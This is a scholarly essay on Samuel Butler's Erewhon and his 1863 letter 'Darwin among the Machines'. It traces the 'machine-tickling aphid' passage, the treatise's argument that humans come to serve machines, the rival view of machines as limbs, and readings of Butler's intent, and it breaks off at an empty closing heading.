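# Samuel Butler's "affectionate machine-tickling aphid" and the idea that humans serve machines

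## The aphid passage and where it came from

"An affectionate machine-tickling aphid" is how *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel by the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902), describes what humans might become if they keep improving their machines. The phrase comes from a treatise within the novel that persuaded the people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, to destroy their advanced machinery. The treatise grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", a letter Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. People still quote both texts in arguments about technological dependence, in which people cannot give up their machines without grave loss, and AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence rather than humanity effectively controls the world.

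The aphid appears in chapter 24, titled *The Machines* in some editions. This is the second of three chapters that quote a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. The treatise's writer, an unnamed Erewhonian, first argues that instruments already outdo the human body. People can see the scenery of the moon only through a telescope, calculating engines "never drop a figure", and a machine stays alert when a man is tired or stupid. He then argues that a man is such a "hive and swarm of parasites" that his body may be more theirs than his, and that he may be no more than another kind of ant-heap. He goes on to ask whether man might turn into a kind of parasite living on the machines, and follows this with a second question: "An affectionate machine-tickling aphid?"

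The treatise writer never mentions aphids again. His next paragraph compares blood corpuscles to people in the streets of a city, after which the narrator skips several pages because he finds them too obscure to translate. The writer has argued only by analogy that if small creatures live on a man without his noticing, a man might be the small creature on something larger. He has not asserted that people will become parasites on their machines, or offered any evidence for it at this point.

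### Ants, aphids and who does the tickling

Aphids are small insects that pierce plants and drink the sap. They excrete the surplus sugar in a liquid called honeydew, which many kinds of ant eat. When an ant strokes an aphid with its antennae, the aphid releases a drop. Ants often guard the aphids they feed from, so naturalists have long compared the two to herdsmen and cattle.

Charles Darwin tried stroking aphids himself and described the result in the chapter on instinct in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He removed all the ants from a group of about a dozen aphids on a dock plant and kept them away for several hours. He watched the aphids through a lens, and none released any liquid. He then tickled and stroked them with a hair, copying the ants as well as he could, but they still released none. When he let an ant back in, it played its antennae over one abdomen after another, and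 each aphid immediately lifted its abdomen and produced a drop. Darwin wanted to know whether any animal acts purely for the good of another species. He concluded that the aphids probably do not, because the liquid is sticky and they likely benefit from having it removed.

Butler knew the *Origin* well. He wrote to Darwin in 1865 that it had "thoroughly fascinated" him, though he knew nothing of natural history. *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand journalism, includes the letter. Darwin's page is therefore the obvious place to look for the source of the joke, though the letter does not prove that Butler had the dock plant in mind when he wrote about a tickling aphid.

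But Butler mixes up the roles. In nature the ant tickles the aphid, which yields honeydew, whereas in his phrase the aphid tickles a machine. The word "tickling" suggests that the human being is the ant, who strokes the machine and gets something sweet in return, but the word "aphid" suggests that the machine should be the ant that keeps him. The word "parasite" in the question just before suggests a third relation, that of an aphid to the plant it drinks from, in which neither keeps the other. So the image leaves open whether people will own the machines, belong to them or merely live off them.

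It is unclear whether Butler mixed the roles on purpose, but the confusion suits the passage, because a few paragraphs later the treatise writer argues that a servant can become a master by steps too small to notice. The word "affectionate" also fits, since it implies that the aphid does not need to be forced.

### The country that broke its machines

*Erewhon* follows a young Englishman who leaves home in 1868 to make his fortune in a colony. He works on a sheep station, then sets out to explore the mountains beyond it. His guide, Chowbok, abandons him, and the Erewhonians capture him. They treat illness as a crime and forbid machines, and they imprison him for owning a watch. He learns their language, lodges with a family named Nosnibor, falls in love with a woman named Arowhena, and escapes with her by balloon.

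This traveller is the narrator of *Erewhon*, and Butler presents the treatise as the narrator's own translation. The translation is unreliable. The narrator admits that the technical terms have probably led him into many errors, and that he substituted English names and ideas where he could not translate. He also leaves out parts of the text. In chapter 23 he gives up on a passage he cannot follow. In the last chapter of *The Machines* he omits a long classification of machines into genera and species, and an argument about free will that he finds obscure. He cannot fill these gaps because he threw away the original during his escape to gain ten minutes.

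The frame puts some distance between Butler and the aphid passage. Butler invents a narrator, who translates a treatise, and the treatise's writer reports the views of opponents he disagrees with. A sentence from these chapters may therefore express the views of Butler, the narrator, the treatise writer or the opponents.

*The Book of the Machines* opens with the earth as a hot, lifeless ball and an imaginary onlooker who would have been sure that consciousness could never arise on it. Since it did arise, the treatise writer sees no reason to rule out some new kind of mind in machinery. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any machine now in existence, and he wants to stop them while people still can.

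In the story, the Erewhonians side with the treatise writer over the one author who makes a serious attempt to answer him, by arguing that machines are only extra limbs of the human body. The treatise writer had asked them to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years and said that anything less would be insufficient, but they settle on 271. They reach that figure after several years of arguing over the mangle, a device for pressing laundry that washerwomen used a good deal. They finally rule the mangle dangerous, and 271 years is just long enough to include it. After the destruction come civil wars that nearly ruin the country. The narrator calls them "reactionary" and declines to describe them.

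### The letter of 1863

Butler wrote the earliest version of these ideas while he was a sheep farmer. A clergyman's son and Cambridge graduate, he had found that he could not honestly take holy orders, and his father refused to let him become a painter. He sailed for New Zealand in 1859. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines that reproduce and evolve, by late 1860 he had set up a sheep run, Mesopotamia Station, some 90 miles from Christchurch. Darwin's book reached him soon after he arrived. In December 1862 he published an unsigned dialogue about it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin received a copy and recommended it to an English editor for its clear and accurate account of his theory.

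Six months later, on 13 June 1863, *The Press* printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter of a few pages. Butler signed it Cellarius, a Latin word for a butler.

Cellarius begins with how quickly machines have developed, comparing the lever, which he takes to be the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time. Animals and plants have changed slowly by comparison, and he wonders where the development of machines is heading. He begins his answer by saying that the vegetable kingdom developed out of the mineral, the animal kingdom followed the vegetable, and now a mechanical kingdom has appeared, of which people have so far seen only the prehistoric specimens.

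He then treats machines as a naturalist would treat species, with usefulness to man in place of natural selection. The watch has descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines even have useless leftover organs. Butler's example, in a footnote, is the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat so that a hot pipe could stand on a table without marking it.

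Cellarius then asks what creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, which he calls one of the great questions of the day. "We are ourselves creating our own successors", he replies. He argues that people give machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and that this ability will do for machines what intellect has done for humanity. The machines will be stronger than people and also better, since they will have no greed, jealousy or guilty conscience.

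Cellarius predicts that humans will be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he expects people to be treated well. People are mostly kind to their animals because they need them, and he argues that machines will likewise need people to feed them, repair them, deliver their young and bury their dead. Machines also have no use for human flesh, so people won't be slaughtered for meat as sheep are. He grants that machines might some day reproduce without help, but he thinks that day is very remote.

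Cellarius then warns that more and more men spend their lives tending machines, and that machine supremacy is only a question of time. He therefore calls for "war to the death" and wants every machine destroyed, without exception, so that humanity can return to its primeval condition. He takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that the servitude has already begun.

Cellarius has just claimed that people will be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they are now, but he never explains why they should fight a war to avoid it.

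### From the letter to the novel

Butler returned to the subject twice in 1865, after he had moved back to England, and took opposite sides. In the 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition*, he recalled that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter for the *Reasoner*, a London paper, where it appeared on 1 July 1865 as "The Mechanical Creation". On 29 July, *The Press* in Christchurch printed his "Lucubratio Ebria", Latin for something like "drunken night thoughts". In this piece Butler argues that machines are additions to the human body. He rejects the view of "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, and who had treated machines as living things and predicted their triumph. Despite the title, Butler assured a correspondent that he had written the piece on tea, in a letter that his friend Henry Festing Jones later printed alongside *Darwin among the Machines*.

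Butler used both lines of argument in the novel. He enlarged the *Reasoner* article again to make the treatise, and took the reply at the end of chapter 25 from "Lucubratio Ebria", in places almost word for word. His memory of the order was unreliable. In 1901 he wrote that the second *Press* article had come out shortly after the first, and that he had no copy. Festing Jones, in his introduction to Butler (1923), *Erewhon or, Over the Range*, identified it as "Lucubratio Ebria", which came out two years after the first. The tobacco pipe of the 1863 footnote also reappears in the novel, in a scene where an Erewhonian gentleman inspects the narrator's pipe and is delighted to find a rudimentary organ.

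Two changes between the letter and the novel affect what the argument amounts to.

The first difference is how much each writer wants destroyed. Cellarius wants every machine destroyed. The treatise writer cannot ask for that, because he thinks that people without any tools, or the knowledge to make new ones, would die out within six weeks. He would like to destroy the inventions of the last five hundred years but offers to settle for those of the last three hundred. Cellarius had used the impossibility of total destruction as a taunt, whereas the treatise writer accepts it.

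The second change is who promises that the machines will be kind. In the letter, Cellarius makes the promise himself. The novel repeats it in much the same words, including the claim that being eaten has made animals happier on the whole, but gives it to opponents whom the treatise writer quotes in order to reject. "With those who can argue in this way I have nothing in common", he writes. He finds it unbearable that anything should surpass his race, however well it treats them, but he does not show that the machines would be cruel. This fills the gap in the letter, because somebody now would refuse the comfortable stable and gives a reason, though not a very good one. Anyone who quotes the promise of kind masters from *Erewhon* as the treatise writer's opinion is therefore crediting him with a view he rejects.

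In the autumn of 1870 a friend suggested that Butler combine his articles into a book, and he worked on the manuscript on Sundays. Chapman & Hall rejected it in 1871. Trübner published *Erewhon, or, Over the range* anonymously in the last days of March 1872, and the edition sold out in about three weeks. A second edition followed that summer. Butler (1919), *Erewhon or Over the Range*, reprints its preface, in which he mentions adding "a few passages" and says he will never touch the work again. In 1901, however, he revised the whole text and added about sixty pages, mainly, he admitted, to extend the copyright. The 1919 and 1923 printings follow that revised text.

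The aphid sentence is in neither of the *Press* pieces, so it is a mistake to credit it to "Darwin among the Machines", the 1863 letter. It is in the revised text, but it probably dates from 1872. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes later passages of the same chapter from pages 207 to 212 of that year's edition, and Butler remembered the treatise as having reached its form by the first edition. This is not proof, because Butler added passages both in the summer of 1872 and in 1901 without listing them in his prefaces.

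## The argument that people come to serve machines, and the novel's reply

The aphid question is a passing joke in a long argument that is better than the joke suggests. The treatise writer spreads the argument's five steps over three chapters, with digressions on potatoes and oysters, and never sets them out in order.

### The five steps

In *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise writer first answers the obvious objection that machines have no consciousness. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window, and an insect-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain. If this behaviour counts as a low form of consciousness, then the higher machines already have the beginnings of it. If it doesn't, then human beings descend from things with no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. Atmore (2014), in *Notes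 on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that this denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that natural processes work the same way at all times. That seems too harsh, since the writer only needs old laws to produce new results, as they do in evolution. But he establishes only that conscious machines are possible and offers little to show how likely they are, though the rest of his argument doesn't depend on them.

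The second step in his argument is that people depend on machines. In chapter 24, *The Machines*, he imagines that every machine, down to the last knife, lever and "rag of clothing", vanishes at one moment, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. Humanity would then die out in six weeks, and any stragglers would be worse than monkeys within a year or two. This proves less than he wants, because it counts knives and clothes as machines, and he means to keep those. He makes a better case from population in chapter 25. Steam has allowed people to multiply, so taking it away would be like suddenly doubling the population with no extra food, rather than returning people to life before steam.

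The treatise writer turns next to competition. Animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by scrapping bad designs and building better ones. Anyone who refuses falls behind his rivals and "will be made uncomfortable in a variety of ways, and perhaps die". The writer says that the machines do not mind if people destroy a whole race of them, as long as a better one follows, and that they punish people only for neglect.

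In the fourth step, the treatise writer answers the objection that machines cannot breed. He grants that nobody will ever see two vapour-engines (steam engines) with their young playing around the door of the shed. But red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, as people are part of the machines'. His critics also point out that no thimble ever made a thimble. He replies that a complicated machine is really "a city or society". Each part of a steam engine has its own specialised breeder, and another department of the system assembles the parts, so the higher machines have many parents instead of two. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this as collective reproduction, in which a varied group of machines reproduces although no single machine copies itself.

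The last step in the argument is that people and machines never clash. The treatise writer himself says that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", but the fuller version comes from opponents he quotes. They expect the change to be too gradual ever to offend anyone's dignity, and they think people and machines will never want things different enough to fight over. They offer this as a comfort, but he sees their readiness to accept it as the danger.

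### A steam railway

Many of the treatise writer's examples come from railways, and a railway shows how the steps of his argument fit together. His argument from competition depends on rival companies, which he does not describe, so this example assumes that two companies serve the same town.

The town has grown since the lines opened, and it now depends on coal and grain that arrive by train. It could not go back to carts without losing people. When one company buys faster engines, the other has to match them or lose its traffic, so both scrap engines that still work. Their orders go to workshops where one machine rolls the boiler plates, another turns the wheels and a third cuts the bolts. None of these machines looks like a steam engine or could make one alone. People carry the drawings and parts between machines, much as bees carry pollen between flowers, and the companies reorder whichever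 design earned the most money.

The treatise writer says the engines employ "an army of servants", including colliers and pitmen, coal merchants, and the crews of the trains and ships that carry the coal. He compares the stoker to a cook for the engine. When one engine whistles and another backs away, he says, the signal reaches the second engine through its driver's ears. In a note that Standard Ebooks prints at the end of the novel, the narrator adds that machines are said to know their drivers and play pranks on strangers. He says he finds the subject interesting but does not believe the treatise writer's theory.

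The treatise writer argues that even the driver, who seems to be the one free agent because he can stop the train whenever he pleases, only pleases to stop where other people have told him to or where something blocks the line. He drives because his masters give him food and warmth, and he will stop driving if they give him too little. The engine needs the same two things, and the company can work out in advance how much the driver and the engine each require. According to the treatise writer, the only difference is that the man is conscious of his wants. Atmore points out another difference, which favours the engine. The company will repair a faulty engine and put it back to work, whereas a driver who misbehaves loses his livelihood and may go to jail.

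The treatise writer then asks whether the people who "drive the driver" are any freer than he is. The answer matters because these people are presumably the managers and owners of the railway, but the narrator leaves it out as too obscure.

Nobody in the town decided to serve an engine. The collier wanted wages, the passenger a cheap fare and the company traffic, and they all got what they wanted.

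### Parasite, bee, dog and slave

The treatise contains several different pictures of what people are to machines, and the pictures disagree about who gains and who is in charge.

| Role of people | Who proposes it | Who benefits | Who controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite, like the aphid | The treatise writer, as a question | People, who live off the machines | Neither gives orders, but people need their host |
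| Pollinator, like the bee | The treatise writer | Both | Neither |
| Domestic animal, like the horse or dog | Opponents he quotes | Both, according to the opponents | The machines |
| Servant or slave, like the stoker | The treatise writer and his opponents | The machines, and people so far as they get food and pay | The machines |

The treatise writer also reverses the parasite image when he says that machines have "preyed upon" people's weakness for material comforts over spiritual goods, which makes humans the host and machines the parasite. *Babbage Meets Darwin* likewise takes Butler to fear that machines will evolve into parasites on their designers. Atmore thinks the parasitism runs both ways, in a partnership that has lost its balance. The text supports both readings, but they are different complaints, because the aphid image makes people the parasites rather than the ones harmed.

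The opponents emphasize the domestic animal, the most comforting of the four roles. They repeat the 1863 letter's promise that machines will be kind because they need people to look after them and their young. They add that the machines will rule "with a rod of iron", but that slaves are tolerably happy under good masters, and that the revolution is ten thousand years away, or ten times that. They also argue that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, and that it would be foolish to envy one's benefactors. Atmore quotes the "rod of iron" passage as part of the Erewhonian case against machines, although it comes from these opponents.

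Their promise of safety holds only while people remain "in any way profitable to the machines", and the treatise writer has already given reasons to doubt that this will last. He has imagined a day when machines will hear one another without a driver's ears. He has also pointed out that a plough gets its power through the stomach of a man or a horse, while a steam engine burns its own fuel. Machines that no longer need people to hear or digest for them might one day not need people to help them reproduce either. He never uses this argument against his opponents, though it would be a better answer than the disgust he expresses.

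The comparison of people to domestic animals has a simpler fault. A farmer decides which of his cattle will breed, but people in the railway workshops decide which machines to build, so the supposed animals control how their supposed masters reproduce. A defender of the comparison would have to argue that competition, rather than human choice, already determines which machines get built.

### Testing the argument

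Atmore observes that arguments from analogy, which infer from some likenesses that there are probably others, run all through the treatise. The treatise writer admits that the parallel between machines and living things will probably never be complete, and says only that there is enough of it to make people "seriously uneasy". A flaw in one comparison therefore does little harm to his argument. His inferences from dependence and competition are a bigger problem.

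Someone who depends on a thing becomes subordinate only when somebody else can withhold it and set terms. The treatise writer says that air is hardly more necessary to life than machines are to civilisation, yet nobody is a servant of the air. He claims that machines do set terms, because they "jib", smash themselves or refuse to work when people neglect them, but an engine that stops because it has no oil is not bargaining. Atmore takes this part as satire, in which machines copy the human tendency to fail and deserve irritation more than fear. There is still a narrower worry that people may be unable to leave an arrangement they have come to dislike, even though nobody is holding them in it.

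It is also hard to say what interests a machine has apart from its owner's. An engine needs coal only if somebody wants it to run. If machines don't mind the scrapheap, as the treatise writer says, then no single machine has anything to gain or lose, and the gain would have to go to machinery as a whole. Other opponents, in chapter 24, argue that machines exist and improve only because they serve human wants. The treatise writer answers that "they serve that they may rule", which assumes a purpose he has not shown they have. His line about material and spiritual interests suggests a better answer. Machines spread by supplying what people will pay for, and people will pay for things that are bad for them, so machines could multiply and harm people without wanting anything. But then the people who make and own the machines also gain, so the complaint is partly against them.

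The argument from competition holds even if no machine is ever alive or conscious, which makes it stronger. The second railway company buys faster engines because the first company did, and armies buy rifles for the same reason. On this argument, people are serving their rivalry with one another rather than the machines. The remedy changes too, because a company that gave up steam by itself would be ruined. The rivals would all have to give it up together, as the Erewhonians do. It probably helps the Erewhonians that they live behind mountains, out of sight of any neighbour who still has engines.

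### Machines as limbs

The one serious reply takes up only a few pages of the novel. Butler gave two reasons for this in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), which Project Gutenberg reproduces. He said he had lost his copy of the article the reply came from, and that "there was more amusement in the other view". The reply follows the article so closely that he must have had an excellent memory or another copy.

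The second Erewhonian writer holds that machines are extra-corporeal limbs, meaning detachable parts of the human body, and that man is a "machinate mammal", a mammal with machines for limbs. Other animals' limbs are all attached to their bodies, while people's machine limbs are scattered around the world, some of them hundreds of miles from their owners. In his view, a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, with the shaft as an extra bone and the iron plate as a new kind of hand. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocketbook holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once.

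If he is right, most of the treatise writer's alarm is misplaced. A man depends on his legs but doesn't serve them, and stoking an engine is no more servile than eating to keep up one's strength. Machines need no reproductive system because people grow them. Atmore calls this an argument from prosthetics and reads it as a charge that the treatise makes a category mistake by treating humanity and machinery as separate. The website Critical Posthumanism likewise compares the novel with modern theories in which technology is inseparable from being human.

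In "Lucubratio Ebria", an 1865 article reprinted in *Samuel Butler's Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 2001), Butler presents the limb theory as a story about evolution. In his account, an ape learned to carry a stick, and over millions of years its descendants came to walk upright with it, then found that it also worked as a weapon and a lever. Bees, he says, have a high civilisation but poor hands, so they never add limbs to their bodies and hardly seem to change, whereas people change every century. Inventions also shape the people who grow up among them: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". *Babbage Meets Darwin* connects this with two ideas in modern biology, the extended phenotype (the effects that an organism's genes have outside its body) and niche construction (in which organisms alter the environment they evolve in). The treatise writer would agree with much of this,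 since he also says that machines "act upon man and make him man".

The second writer does have one fear that is absent from the 1865 article. He thinks machines will make people's powers so equal that physical competition will slacken, and people of "inferior physique" will survive and pass their weakness on. The whole body might become a rudimentary organ, like the knob on the narrator's pipe, leaving a man who is only "soul and mechanism". He offers no evidence for this. *Babbage Meets Darwin* combines this fear with that of parasitic machines into a single warning from Butler, but in the novel it comes from the writer who defends machines. It is also in some tension with the treatise writer's claim that machines spur competition, although the treatise writer is mainly concerned with rivalry over machines and the second writer with the survival of weak bodies.

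The second writer treats machines as limbs that can be bought, so the rich have more of them. He classifies people by horsepower and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs. He considers a man who can "tack on a special train to his identity" more highly organised than one who has only his legs, and says the souls of the poor stick in matter like a fly in treacle. In his view, the poor therefore respect the rich as naturally as a dog respects a man. In the article, Butler had called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had ever seen, but added that a man with a thousand horsepower was only more highly organised than a man with one, not better. The second writer drops this reservation and approves of the feeling that "those who are worth most are the worthiest".

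The mockery exposes a weakness in the limb theory. The comparison to a dog and its master returns from the kind-masters argument, now with a banker as the master. In both versions, the well-developed man owns "a large box upon wheels, two horses, and a coachman", so the theory counts the coachman, another man, as one of his limbs.

### What divides the two writers

Both writers accept that people and machines have shaped each other. They disagree about whether people's own purposes still determine what gets built and how people spend their days. The second writer thinks they do, while the treatise writer thinks the growth of machinery has begun to determine these things instead. The answer may also differ from person to person, because a company can use an engine as a limb while the man who stokes it has to serve it.

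One kind of evidence is whether people can stop using a machine. In *Unconscious Memory*, Butler described machines as limbs that we carry about or leave at home "at pleasure". That is true of an umbrella, but a town that depends on the railway for coal and grain cannot do without it. Another kind of evidence is whether a machine keeps spreading when its users know that it makes them worse off. This would favour the treatise writer only if the machine's owners were not gaining from it, since otherwise their interests would be enough to explain its spread.

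The most direct evidence is how much of the work of feeding, steering and building machines people still do. A machine that fed itself, heard for itself and built other machines would no longer be an extension of anyone's body. In 1872 steam engines had their own furnaces and could regulate their own speed, but people still dug the coal, drove the trains and ran the workshops. On that evidence the second writer had the better case at the time. The treatise writer could accept this without giving up his own argument, because he never claimed to fear existing machines.

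## Whether Butler meant a joke, a satire or a warning

Butler explained the machine chapters at least five times between 1872 and 1901, and his explanations do not agree. Readers have taken the chapters as mockery of Darwin, as a parody of bad reasoning, as a serious inquiry into whether living things are machines, and as a protest about people who already spend their lives serving machines. Each reading has some evidence, and more than one could be true.

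### Mockery of Darwin

Some reviewers in 1872 understandably thought Butler was laughing at Darwin. The treatise writer takes ideas from the *Origin*, such as common descent, lost connecting links and useless leftover organs, and applies them to machines. The Erewhonian who gave the narrator the treatise reasons in the same way about a tobacco pipe. A sceptical reader might decide that something is wrong with reasoning that can give a pipe ancestors. Readers also had reason to expect the book to mock someone. *The New Gulliver*, a review published in The Spectator on 20 April 1872, compared the anonymous author to Swift and called the book "thoroughly bitter and contemptuous in its drift".

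Scholars still disagree about whether Butler wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Atmore thinks Butler was partly targeting Darwin's move from artificial selection, in which a breeder chooses, to natural selection, in which nobody does. Machines would suit that criticism, because they improve only when somebody picks the better ones. But Butler had already separated the two kinds of selection in 1863, in the footnote about the pipe. There, his Cellarius explains that leftover organs are rarer in machines because human selection works faster than natural selection, and adds that man may make mistakes but nature, in the long run, never does. A writer trying to catch Darwin out seems unlikely to have said this, and Atmore himself finds the novel less critical of Darwin than people commonly suppose.

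The dates also count against this reading, because Butler fell out with Darwin only later. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled that while finishing a book in 1877 he still hoped it would be "an adjunct to Darwinism". He changed his mind that autumn, after a friend sent him a book by St George Mivart, a critic of natural selection. By 1880 he was attacking Darwin in print for slighting earlier evolutionists, yet he described his younger self as one of Darwin's "many enthusiastic admirers", when it would have suited him to claim that he had seen through the theory years before.

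### A parody of a bishop

Butler denied the charge directly to Darwin in a letter six weeks after the novel came out (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, in the Darwin correspondence). He called the idea that machines are about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel, he wanted to use it to show "how easy it is to be plausible" with a little ingenuity and distortion. He was also targeting the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop.

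Joseph Butler wrote against deists, who believed that God made the world but rejected the Bible as revelation. He argued that nature and scripture contain the same kinds of difficulty, so anyone who believes in a maker of nature despite its difficulties has no good reason to reject scripture for similar ones. He did not try to prove Christianity outright.

He defended life after death in a similar way. People pass from the womb to infancy and then to adulthood, and worms turn into flies, so he thought it would be in keeping with nature for people to pass at death into a state just as different from this life. He also argued that we see with our eyes much as we see with glasses, and that a man who loses a limb is still the same man. The body might therefore be a set of instruments that its owner could outlive. He admitted that these arguments showed only what was probable, but he held that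 people have to act on probability, especially when much is at stake.

The treatise writer argues much as Bishop Joseph Butler did. He suggests that a new kind of mind might one day differ from all existing ones as much as animal minds differ from those of plants. In *The Machines*, he calls the eye a machine for "the little creature that sits behind in his brain". He answers an objection by pointing to something equally odd in nature, the clover that needs a bee. Like the bishop, he thinks an incomplete parallel is enough to oblige people to act. The bishop had used this sort of reasoning to make heaven believable, and a reader may trust it less after noticing that it works about equally well for the rule of steam engines.

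Atmore identifies William Paley as a related target of the satire. Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) argued that animal bodies are as complex as machines and so must have had a designer. The treatise writer starts from the same comparison between animals and machines but concludes that machines may come alive.

Butler gave Darwin several reasons for hiding his target. He said the book already contained as much heresy as it could bear. Explaining the target would also have made the argument less plausible, and he was counting on its plausibility to help the book succeed. He also thought a puzzle would make people think for themselves, and compared it to "Who's Griffiths?", a slogan a safe-maker had painted on walls.

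He told the public less in his preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, which the New Zealand Electronic Text Collection reproduces as *Preface to Second Edition*. There he regretted that some reviewers had seen an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to an absurdity. He was surprised that none of them had thought of the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" seemed most naturally aimed. He did not name the book but said the hint should be enough.

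### How far to trust the letter

Butler had good reason to placate Darwin. The philosopher Barry Allen notes in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (2023) that Darwin had been a friend of Butler's father since their schooldays. Eight days after sending the letter, Butler visited Darwin at home, and he thanked him in another letter, *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*. In it he admitted that he had not sent the first edition because he was unsure how far Darwin would approve of it, and said the new preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

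The timing is suspicious too, because Samuel Butler named Joseph Butler as his target only after reviewers had accused him of mocking Darwin. In *Unconscious Memory*, when he described writing the novel, he spoke of amusement and no longer mentioned a target.

Butler probably did not invent the target, though. He repeated the hint in print, where any clergyman could work it out. It was also slightly awkward to tell Darwin, who had quoted Joseph Butler's *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*. Someone who only wanted to please Darwin could have chosen a safer target. Allen objects that a satirist who expects readers to miss his intention "is writing in the wrong genre", but Samuel Butler had explained why he wanted them to miss it. His explanation applies only to the novel, however. By his own account the idea began as fun, so satirizing the *Analogy* does not explain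 the letter of 1863.

Butler's later remarks on the whole novel are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of his explanations. In the 1901 *Preface to the Revised Edition*, he wrote that there was "no central idea underlying *Erewhon*". In February 1902, annoyed by a reviewer, he insisted in a letter to *The Spectator*, printed as *"Erewhon" and the "Spectator"*, that his object had been plain all along. He said it was to uphold the conscience of a man's best peers as his safest moral guide, which has no obvious connection with machines.

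### The clockwork mouse

In *Unconscious Memory*, Butler gave a more serious account of how the 1863 letter began. Reading Darwin had made him wonder where the first living things came from. He thought that if they had developed from lifeless matter, life might be nothing more than very intricate mechanism.

Butler explained this with a toy mouse. A cat will pounce on a clockwork mouse that runs a few yards, because it looks and moves like a real one. A better toy, which could stop and start again, pretend to eat and wash its face, might fool people at first. If a machine had a suitable response to every emergency of life, people would have to call it alive. Butler wondered whether a man was just such a toy, able to run for seventy or eighty years instead of seconds. If people were only complicated machines, he saw no reason why other machines could not become complicated enough to count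 as living. He "drew the inference about machines becoming animate" and wrote the sketch that *The Press* printed.

This is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Darwin that he had begun "without a particle of serious meaning". Both accounts could be true, since he also says that he distrusted the hypothesis, got plenty of amusement from it and soon left it for the view of machines as limbs, which he believed more. In the 1901 preface he wrote that the limb view had eventually brought him to the theory of his 1877 book *Life and Habit*, and that he still thought the theory "quite sound". He had treated machines as limbs, and he next tried treating limbs as machines that living things had made for themselves, which meant he had to explain how a creature could make an eye without knowing how.

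In *Life and Habit*, Butler argues that parents and offspring are one continuous person, so an embryo grows eyes and a newborn swallows by unconsciously remembering what it did in earlier generations. Long repetition has made these actions automatic, just as a practised pianist plays without attending to each note.

While working out the theory, Samuel Butler reread the essay on personal identity that Joseph Butler had published with the *Analogy*. He reasoned that if a man of eighty is the same person as the baby he once was, then the baby can equally claim to be the same person as its parents. He had reached this point by about the spring of 1874, within two years of telling Darwin that he had aimed a parody at the *Analogy*. He was now using Joseph Butler's essay to build a theory he believed in.

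Allen gives particular weight to a remark from 1887, when Butler said that all his other writing on biology developed from the machine chapters, although he had not fully known what he meant when he wrote them. Allen calls him "a satirist captured by a serious thought", namely that there is no sharp line between living things and machines. This reading fits Butler's later books better than his letter to Darwin does.

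But Butler had a motive in 1880 as well, because it helped him to trace his theory of memory back to 1863. Ewald Hering, a professor in Prague, had published much the same theory ten years earlier, and Butler wanted to show that he had reached it independently. He admitted, though, that he could not remember exactly what he had thought in 1863. Allen also quotes the treatise writer's claim that men and machines differ in degree rather than kind as if it were Butler's own. Butler held a similar view by 1880, but said he had come to it "only of late".

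Butler could have been serious about the likeness between machines and living things without fearing that machines would take over. He never mentions that fear in his 1880 account of how he came to write about machines.

### People who tend machines

The treatise writer asks how many people spend their whole lives, "from the cradle to the grave", tending machines by night and day. In the 1863 letter, Butler's Cellarius had complained that "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". These lines describe the present and would be just as troubling if no machine ever became conscious.

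Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). Joost Rekveld, who reprints Butler's letter on his website, reports that Mumford considered only the closing call to destroy all machines not entirely serious. On this reading, Butler was serious about humans serving machines and joking only about the remedy. That is a reasonable way to use the letter, but it is harder to defend as an account of what Butler meant, because the tone does not change at the last paragraph. Earlier in the letter, Cellarius calls a watch a "little animal" and admires the "intelligent play" of its parts.

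Atmore connects the novel with the "machinery question", the nineteenth-century argument about what industrial machines were doing to society. Thomas Carlyle and Karl Marx were on the hostile side, while Andrew Ure, in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), welcomed the prospect of people serving machines. Critics of the factories had said since the 1830s that textile workers "tended" power looms, so Butler's wording would have been familiar. Forced labour returns at the end of the novel, when the narrator, back in England, plans to send Erewhonians to the sugar districts of Queensland as indentured workers, who "could be packed closely and fed at a very reasonable cost". The plan is hard to read as anything but an attack on people who treat others as freight.

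Still, the treatise writer wants to destroy the machines to save his race's supremacy, and he shows little interest in improving stokers' lives. Atmore thinks Butler was unusual in treating the machinery question as a matter of theology rather than of social relations. Butler does not mention workers when he explains the chapters in his letters to Darwin, in *Unconscious Memory*, or in either preface. The text contains social criticism, but there is little sign that this was the reason Butler wrote it.

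### The treatise writer's ancestors

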